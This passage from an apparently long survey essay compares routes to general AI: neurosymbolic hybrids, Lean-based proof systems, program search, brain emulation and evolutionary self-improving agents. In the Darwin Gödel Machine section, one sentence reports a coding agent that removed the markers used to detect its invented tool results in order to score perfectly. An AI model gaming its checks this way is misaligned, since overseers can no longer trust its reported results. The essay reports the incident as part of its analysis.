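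The simplest design lets a neural network call a symbolic tool. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes one such system, PAL, in which an LLM translates a question into Python code, an interpreter runs the code, and the LLM puts the result into words. Suppose the question is how many eggs a farmer has left after starting with 250 and filling 17 boxes of 12. If the LLM writes 250 − 17 × 12, the interpreter returns the correct answer, 46. The interpreter guarantees correct arithmetic but not a correct translation, so it returns 233 if the LLM writes 250 − 17 instead.

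A network can also guide a symbolic search. The chess program Stockfish uses rules to generate legal moves, and a network estimates how good the resulting positions are, so the program can spend its time on the promising ones.

Another approach builds logic into training. Suppose the designers of an image classifier want it to respect the rule that every cat is an animal. For one photograph, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.6. If we treat the two labels as independent, the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and holds with probability 0.64. A method called semantic loss adds −ln 0.64, or about 0.45, to the ordinary loss. The designers want the network to reduce this penalty by raising "animal", and raising it to 0.95 cuts the penalty to 0.05. But lowering "cat" to 0.1 cuts it to 0.04, so the network can also satisfy the rule by failing to recognize cats.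 Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, acknowledge this kind of problem and add that a trained network may still break a rule it was trained to follow.

The remaining design, program synthesis, searches for a program that fits a set of examples. It resembles PAL, except that the problem isn't described in words, so the system has to infer the rule from the examples.

Hybrids can need far less training data than purely neural systems. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told the journal *Nature*, where the Scientific American article first appeared, that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about simple scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao's hybrid, which used a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, needed a tenth as many. With a hundredth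 as many, it still reached 92%. This is good evidence for hybrids where people can say in advance which properties and relations matter, but a general system would have to find most of them itself.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, solves geometry problems by alternating between a symbolic deduction engine and a neural language model. The engine applies written rules of geometry and solves equations about angles and lengths to derive everything it can from the given figure. If the results do not include the desired conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point to add to the figure, and the engine tries again.

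For example, the task might be to prove that if the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too. If the engine gets stuck, the language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can derive that they are congruent and that the two angles are equal. Choosing D is the inventive step, because there are infinitely many points to add and no rule picks out the useful one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, since the engine makes all the deductions.

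The language model learned from synthetic examples instead of human proofs. A program drew random figures, the engine derived what followed, and the program then traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Any point that the proof needed but the statement didn't mention became an example of a helpful addition. The team tested several versions on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

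| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

At that time, both parts were clearly necessary. The learned suggestions also worked better than the hand-written ones, though the engine still relied on geometry that people had entered.

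AlphaProof needs less of that, because it works in Lean, a proof checker with a general language for mathematical statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers, a = 2i + 1 and b = 2j + 1, is even, for example, the proof must supply a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. AlphaProof's network proposes several next steps, each with a probability, and Lean carries them out and returns what remains to be proved. If the network proposes k = i + j, Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal, 2i + 2j + 2 = 2i + 2j, is false and cannot be proved. If it proposes k = i + j + 1, Lean's arithmetic procedure finishes the proof. The network also estimates how promising each remaining goal is, and a tree search gives the more promising branches more attempts.

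AlphaProof learned by reinforcement, with rewards for the proofs it completed. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to train on, and AlphaProof practised on some 80 million formal problems. When it meets a very hard problem, it generates variants of it and trains on them before trying again.

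Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours. A year later, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold, writing its proofs in ordinary language and using no tools.

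Systems that use Lean also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system of the same name that solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. Competition problems therefore no longer distinguish the two approaches.

### Lean in the mathematics of autumn 2026

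In its best-known results of 2026, OpenAI used Lean mainly to confirm proofs that its models had already found. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a roughly 90-year-old question. According to the company's timetable, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the argument was finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

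OpenAI followed the same order for ten results in August. According to the account that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. In October the company released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more formal versions as it obtained them, so many of the proofs evidently existed in ordinary language first. A proof checker may still have helped earlier, as a grader during training, but these accounts describe only the search for each proof.

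Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested agents that write formal proofs and check them with Lean. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing and checking proofs solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

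Maestro makes fuller use of failed checks. When an agent fails to prove a lemma (an intermediate result), it reports why. A coordinator then decides whether to offer guidance, correct the lemma or abandon that part of the plan. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro found its own proofs of 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the model's usual coding agent did so for 19. MathEye, described in *From Sorry to QED* (Feng, 2026), replaces failed fragments of a proof with placeholders so that Lean can check the rest. It then asks a mathematician about the few most important gaps. It completed 28 of 30 proofs this way. In both systems, Lean's feedback affects what the network tries next.

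Whether Lean checks the proof during or after the search, someone has to make sure that it is checking the right statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, which is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

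Checking a statement can be hard. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Still, reading definitions is usually far easier than following a proof. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), a self-declared "math noob", describes spending a month with AI models and proving a 50-year-old conjecture in Lean. Abramov could rely on Lean to check the proof and on people who knew the field to check the statement.

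### Chollet's search for short programs

François Chollet wants program search at the core of a general system. In his view, learning a skill means finding a program that produces it, and an intelligent system finds the program from very few examples.

Suppose such a system has operations on lists, including "sort", "reverse" and "double". In the first example it sees, [2, 1] becomes [2, 4]. Both "sort, then double" and "reverse, then double" fit. In the second, [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 4, 6], which rules out reversing. The system has now learned from two examples an exact rule that works on lists of any length. When several programs fit, the system prefers the shortest, much as AIXI does.

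The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 100 operations, there are 10¹⁶ possible eight-step programs, and testing a million per second would take over 300 years. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, 390,625 programs would remain, and testing them all would take less than half a second. Chollet would use neural networks to guide the search this way. The system would also save useful pieces of successful programs as new operations, so later programs would need fewer steps.

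In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a laboratory to pursue the idea. Ndea is so far better known for its plan than for results, and it holds none of the leading scores on Chollet's ARC benchmarks. Some of the best evidence that guided program search works comes from elsewhere. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and solved 50% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered directly.

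Since then LLMs have become so good at guessing the right program that they need much less search. This supports Chollet's view that programs are a good way to represent new skills, but it means Ndea has to show that its search can find programs that an LLM would miss, or that its network can learn to guide the search from far less data. Many skills, such as recognising sarcasm, also seem to have no short program, so a system of this kind would still need networks for many everyday tasks.

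### The case for more deliberate hybrids

Belle and Marcus argue that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for progress towards general-purpose AI, though not sufficient. A neural network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may give some probability to an output that breaks a rule. It also has trouble absorbing expert knowledge and handling situations unlike its training data. Belle and Marcus find it hard to imagine any other approach that would fix these problems rigorously.

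Belle and Marcus make a strong point about guarantees. A hospital can write a three-line program that rejects every drug dose above a limit, whereas more training can only make a network's mistakes rarer. But the program can't tell whether the doctor chose the right drug, and people have general intelligence without such guarantees. The argument therefore supports adding symbolic checks to hospital AI more than the claim that general intelligence requires them. Belle and Marcus also cite studies from 2022 and 2025 in which LLMs failed at planning and at carrying out procedures. Given the mathematical results of 2026, those studies are a poor guide to what LLMs can do now.

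Belle and Marcus accept many kinds of hybrid, but d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, recommends a cycle of extracting rules from a partly trained network, reasoning about them formally, putting the results back into a smaller network, and training again. For example, a network might learn from pictures that tower X is taller than Y, Y is taller than Z, and X is taller than Z. The system can then extract the general rule and apply it to any set of towers, or to numbers. D'Avila Garcez takes AGI to mean adapting to novelty from a few examples, and expects reusable rules to reduce the data each new task needs.

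The weak point is extracting symbolic rules from the network. D'Avila Garcez calls this the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for a network the size of an LLM. The claim that symbolic rules eliminate accumulating errors is also too strong, because it holds only for rules without exceptions, such as the transitivity of "taller than". If a rule is right only 95% of the time, errors build up over a chain of steps just as they do when an LLM agent works on a long task, even if the logic is exact.

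*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, lists further difficulties. A network spreads its knowledge of bicycles over a huge number of weights, while a rule needs a symbol that either applies or doesn't, and translating between the two is hard. The two parts also reason differently, so a hybrid needs a way to determine which part should act, what information to pass between them, and what to do when they disagree.

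Suppose a car's network assigns a 97% probability that a sign shows a limit of 80, but the car also has a rule that residential streets never allow more than 50. The network may have misread the sign, or the map may wrongly mark the street as residential. AlphaProof never faces this problem, because Lean's check always overrides the network's output. Most real-world situations have no such check, and Jensen and colleagues found no universal approach to resolving these conflicts.

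The Scientific American article quotes Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, as saying that a flexible "conductor" able to coordinate both kinds of AI in any subject "would be AGI for me". In today's agents, the LLM does most of this coordination, choosing when to write code and whether to rely on the result. This ability is learned and imperfect, but it works in almost any subject.

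### The dispute over tools

Gary Marcus considers these agents already neurosymbolic. He argued in a 2025 essay that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrids, because both models did better with code and other tools. Belle and Marcus likewise count code interpreters as a neurosymbolic approach, and complain that people credit the network with reasoning that a symbolic tool performs. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. D'Avila Garcez uses a slightly different criterion, under which an agent that runs the code it writes is neurosymbolic, but an LLM is not neurosymbolic just because its input and output are symbols.

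Sutton still holds that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as he told *Nature* in the article that Scientific American reprinted. The important words are "manually crafted". A Python interpreter contains the exact rules of a language but nothing about mazes or fluids, so an LLM that learns to use it hardly violates the bitter lesson. For example, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote a widely used compression library in Lean, then proved the code correct for every possible input.

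Experts wrote and checked Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that comes with Lean, and Python programmers rely on libraries too, so the claim that nobody entered knowledge by hand is overstated. LeCun's view that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with neural-network learning is even harder to defend, because AlphaProof's network learned from Lean's checks of its proofs.

The discoveries support the opponents of designed hybrids. OpenAI's model won its Olympiad gold without tools, and the proof about fluids was written before it was formalised in Lean. OpenAI also reports that a general-purpose model disproved a long-standing conjecture about points in the plane without special training in mathematics or a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Symbolic methods could still have helped, because an agent that works for 88 hours may run a lot of code.

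To separate the two readings, researchers could give several successive generations of LLMs the same unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computation, under three conditions: no tools, a plain interpreter, and an interpreter plus symbolic parts designed by specialists in the subject. If Marcus is right about hybrids in general, the LLMs without tools should do worse than the others however long they reason. If he is also right that AI needs more deliberate symbolic design, the LLMs with specialist-designed parts should keep their lead over those with a plain interpreter as the networks improve. If Sutton is right, that lead should shrink towards zero.

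A middle outcome looks most probable, in which exact tools remain valuable but specialist designs lose their advantage. AlphaGeometry needed hand-written geometry rules in 2024, AlphaProof replaced most of these with a general proof language, and by 2026 OpenAI's models were finding proofs first and formalising them later. But these systems differ in size, training and computing budget as well as in design, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where a checker can determine with certainty whether an answer is right.

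## Can general intelligence be copied from the brain or produced by evolution?

Every design described so far is an invention that its makers hope will turn out to be general. Other researchers start from the human brain, which already has general intelligence, or from evolution, which produced the brain. Their advantage is that the brain is made of ordinary matter and is known to be generally intelligent, whereas nobody has shown that a transformer with a code interpreter can be.

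### What the existence proof proves

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They argue that evolution, a blind and purely mechanical process, produced human intelligence, so human engineers can probably do it too, and before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects showed to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

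The argument is much better evidence that general intelligence is possible than that it will arrive soon. People had watched birds throughout history before the Wright brothers flew, so they couldn't have predicted from birds when aeroplanes would arrive. They couldn't have copied the design from birds either, since aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence also doesn't show that intelligence is fairly easy to produce. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. People would find this whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so this fact alone can't show which is true. Octopuses are better evidence. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when neither had much of a brain, and they still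 became good at solving problems. Humans would exist even if octopuses had stayed as simple as clams, so this kind of selection doesn't explain octopuses' abilities. But octopuses never reached human-level intelligence, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to get from their level to ours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but that on some common assumptions it still might be.

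The existence proof therefore shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but not how long it would take to build another. That depends partly on how much of the brain an engineer has to copy.

### Copying the wiring

Whole brain emulation would copy the most from the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the causes and effects inside a brain, at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. An LLM trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would contain the memory itself, or report that there was none. Emulation is attractive as a route to AGI because nobody would need to understand intelligence. A good enough copy of a generally intelligent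 person would be generally intelligent.

The work starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Finally, a program simulates the neurons. A common simple model treats each one as a leaky container of charge:

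τ × dV/dt = −V + I

V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the combined input from other neurons, and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V drops back to 0, and the voltage of every neuron it connects to rises or falls slightly. If the threshold is 20 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds, a steady input of 15 never makes the neuron fire, while an input of 30 makes it fire about every 22 milliseconds.

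The newest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Mammals are far behind:

| Animal | Largest map at the level of single connections | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | All of it, plus the nerve cord |
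| Mouse | 1 mm³, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | About 0.2% |
| Human | 1 mm³, with about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 | About 0.00007% |

The mouse map is more useful than its size suggests because the data combine wiring with activity. Researchers recorded the mouse's brain activity while it watched short video clips (Princeton University, 2025). The next target is the hippocampus, which makes up 2–3% of the mouse brain, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*.

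A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many as the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva. Before compression, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte disks. Because dead tissue can be imaged slowly, these are obstacles of cost, and costs may keep falling.

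Recording a living brain is harder than mapping its wiring. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't supply most of the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength of each connection. Nobody has yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The best recordings of zebrafish larvae cover about 80%, but they are roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, in 1986, but forty years later simulations of it still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

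In March 2026 the chief executive of a startup, Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) claims much less. Every 15 milliseconds, signals for virtual dust or sugar enter a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The program then reads a few hand-picked neurons as commands such as "forward" or "groom", which are carried out by software that has already learned to move like a fly. The system largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

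An experiment published in August shows that the objection is serious. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the virtual body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to use whatever signals the worm's wiring produced.

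Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. It is better to test whether a model predicts what individual neurons do, especially when an experimenter switches some of them off. The brain model that Eon borrowed has had some success at this, correctly predicting which neurons respond to particular tastes and touches. So wiring clearly carries a lot of information about function, but probably not enough by itself. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva, which should help researchers find out what else a model needs.

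Another approach is to model the brain without mapping its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, along with doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model fitted to recordings may predict them well without working as the brain does, like the LLM with the diary. True emulation would give the surest result of any route to AGI, but the gap between a fly's brain and a human's makes it very unlikely to arrive first.

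### Copying the learning algorithm

Brain-like AGI would require only the brain's learning algorithm, not a scan of anyone's brain, and would learn from scratch, as a baby does. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that this algorithm is fairly simple and that LLMs don't have it. He counts a system as AGI only if it could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

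Byrnes begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and has broadly the same structure in the regions that handle sight, speech and planning. Byrnes infers that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections. The brain's algorithm must also fit into the genome, which is small. And little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that LLM developers make up for its absence with enormous computation and engineering.

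Experiments on ferrets support the claim about the cortex. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that they had redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals seemed to see with them. But the rewired region was less orderly than a normal visual cortex, so the regions are not fully interchangeable.

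The argument from the genome is weaker. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, but the code that defines and trains a basic LLM takes up less than a megabyte, so the brain's algorithm could be a thousand times longer than an LLM's and still fit in the genome. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the small genetic difference between the species could also mean that evolution mostly scaled up a design that already worked, as a believer in scaling would expect. Inventing farming and rockets also took more than one brain. Humans needed language and accumulated knowledge to do it, and our species had neither farming nor rockets for most of its roughly 300,000 years.

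Even if the brain does have an algorithm that LLMs lack, it may not be in the cortex. On one reading of the evidence, the cortex mainly builds a large predictive model of the world, which is roughly what a transformer does with text. LLMs more obviously lack a counterpart to the structures beneath the cortex. The basal ganglia help to select actions and learn from reward, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger. If these structures contain what is missing, AGI could consist of something like today's networks with new parts attached, and the neural school would survive, whereas Byrnes's version would replace it. It's hard to choose between these two views because, as Byrnes stresses, nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer does, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

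Byrnes also answers the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. In 2025 he pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis dates from 1859, so a valuable idea can stay out of reach for more than a century. He expects LLMs to be only useful tools in the search for the next paradigm, like a software library. That expectation looks less safe now that OpenAI's models find research-level proofs themselves.

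### Copying the physical units

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's hardware. An ordinary processor keeps its data in a separate memory and uses much of its energy moving data back and forth. A neuromorphic chip places memory beside many small artificial neurons, which communicate in brief pulses and use little power when they are not signaling. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has up to 1.15 billion such neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts.

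Hala Point has far more neurons than a mouse, but that doesn't make it as intelligent as one. Its neurons do nothing useful until someone decides how to connect them and how the connections should change with experience. Those decisions are the wiring and the learning algorithm, which the other two approaches try to copy. An ordinary computer with enough memory can run the same network of pulses, but more slowly and at greater expense.

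Cheaper hardware could still help indirectly by lowering the cost of testing a theory of intelligence, but researchers would have to develop the theory first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one leading graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse-sized brain fast enough, but would have less than a third of the necessary memory. Large emulations depend mainly on memory and on the connections between chips, both of which neuromorphic designs aim to improve.

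### The cost of running evolution again

A developer who has no theory of intelligence could in principle simulate natural selection until intelligence appears. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what this would cost. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴, and they allow ten times as many to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature:

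10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

A million AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would together perform 10²¹ and need about 10¹⁶ years to finish, hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail a neuron needs, although the low end calculated from their own inputs is nearer 10³⁴.

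The estimate may be far too high, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of it was driven by other pressures, such as the continual competition between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Testing a creature may also take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life.

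The estimate may also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which nature supplied. A realistic electrical model of each neuron would multiply the computation by about a thousand. The number of runs needed also depends on luck. If only one planet in a thousand with animals like ours goes on to produce human-level intelligence, a developer should expect to run the whole simulation about a thousand times.

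Shulman and Bostrom say that clever design might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 5 would still leave the task 100 billion times too large for the million chips. A reduction of 25 would leave 10¹² operations per second, fewer than an ordinary graphics card can perform. The calculation shows that a straightforward replay of evolution is hopeless. Whether evolution is a practical route to AGI depends almost entirely on how much more efficient the search can be than natural evolution.

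### Evolutionary search with an LLM

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed letting a search process design the AI. Most researchers follow what Clune calls the "manual AI approach", in which people invent the parts of an intelligent system and then try to put them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn to produce general intelligence by itself. It would search for network designs and the learning algorithms that train them, and generate the environments in which they learn. Clune argued that either approach might produce general intelligence first.

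The environments may be the least familiar part of the plan. In a 2019 system called POET, which Clune helped to build, a program invented obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while the walkers evolved to cross them. The program kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moved a walker to a different course. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that direct training could not solve. They had gained the necessary skills on other courses, an advantage natural evolution also has.

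*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, applies the idea to agents that write software. Its name refers to a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are hardly ever available, so the newer system tests each change instead. It works in a loop:

1. An archive starts with a single coding agent, built around an existing LLM.
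2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well but also gives weaker ones a chance.
3. The parent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Keeping the weaker agents matters because a change that looks useless now may lead to a good one several generations later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The agents gained better editing tools and began comparing several solutions. One agent, which was supposed to stop inventing the results of tools it had never run, cheated its way to a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect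 the invented results.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month of 2025, evolves solutions to particular problems instead of evolving agents. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. An LLM receives some of the best attempts so far and suggests edits, and the highest-scoring results go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it sped up part of the training of Gemini, the LLM that AlphaEvolve uses.

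Both systems get their variation from an LLM, rather than from random mutation as in natural evolution. A random change to a program usually breaks it, while an LLM suggests changes that a programmer might try. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use of LLMs, as "intelligent mutation operators", to work published in 2023. Using an LLM probably makes the search many orders of magnitude more efficient, but it also makes the search depend on the neural school. The puzzle solver AlexNot evolves programs without an LLM, but neither it nor any comparable system comes near AlphaEvolve's results.

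The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved only the harness and never changed the LLM's weights. Six months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on the standard version of SWE-bench with an ordinary harness, so a better model helped more than 80 rounds of evolution around an older one did. The two kinds of improvement can add up, and later systems have refined the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the success of all an agent's descendants to guide the search. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit its own self-modification procedure, which was fixed in the original.

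These systems also need a way to score candidates. AlphaEvolve can count the multiplications an algorithm uses, but nobody has an automatic test for general intelligence that a search could not exploit. Clune proposes continually generating new environments, but this requires a way to decide which environments are worth having. Some researchers now use an LLM to judge which tasks people would find interesting, so these systems rely on the neural school for part of the selection as well as the variation.

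For now, evolutionary search is mostly an addition to LLMs. It would become a rival if it found new learning algorithms, the part of Clune's plan that the Darwin Gödel Machine did not attempt. An LLM could propose thousands of these algorithms, and the search could keep one that replaces the neural school's methods and needs neither a transformer nor training by small changes to weights.

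## How well have AI researchers predicted which approach would win?

An evolutionary search might one day find a learning algorithm that replaces every present school, but we can't tell how likely that is by studying the schools. Past forecasts offer another kind of evidence. Since 1957, researchers have been predicting what machines would soon do and which methods would let them do it, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

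### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs. Simon had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

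This forecast rested on a handful of working programs. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had written one that found proofs in logic using heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of trying every possibility. Other programs could tell the letter O from an A, play fair checkers or design small electric motors. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the passage in which Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". Even so, he expected heuristics to let computers tackle problems for which nobody has a formula, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive has to find words instead of numbers.

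The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction arguably came true a year earlier, when the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Critics still disagree about computer music, and most psychological theories are still not programs.

Both late successes came from symbolic programs, so Simon and Newell had the right school, at least for a while. Deep Blue supports them less than it seems to, because it examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas they were studying the selective search that people do. Neural networks have since taken over much of this work. They judge positions for the best chess programs and find the most important machine-made proofs, and LLMs can draft a sick-leave policy for an executive.

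In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", a forecast that AGIRecord's *simon-1965* lists among the failures. When the twenty years were up in 1985, the best-known expert systems were configuring minicomputers. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange with William Rapaport, Simon calls the four predictions of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and adds that he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is defensible for chess and mathematics if a thirty-year delay doesn't matter, but the delay mattered a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund.

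### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks attracted bold forecasts at the same time. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which was funding his work, presented the perceptron, a simple neural network, to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration, in which an IBM computer simulated the network and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field of view. The network named the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech from one language into another. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

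The demonstration was a poor basis for these predictions. The network compared patterns by how much they overlapped, regardless of shape, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side. Yet phones now use neural networks to recognise faces and translate speech. Rosenblatt picked the right school for these tasks, though it took about half a century to succeed at them.

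Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured symbolic AI, spent years working out what perceptrons could not do. In the version they studied, each association unit receives signals from some of the points on a retina through fixed connections. An output unit fires if the weighted sum of the association units' signals exceeds a threshold, and only the weights in this sum are learned.

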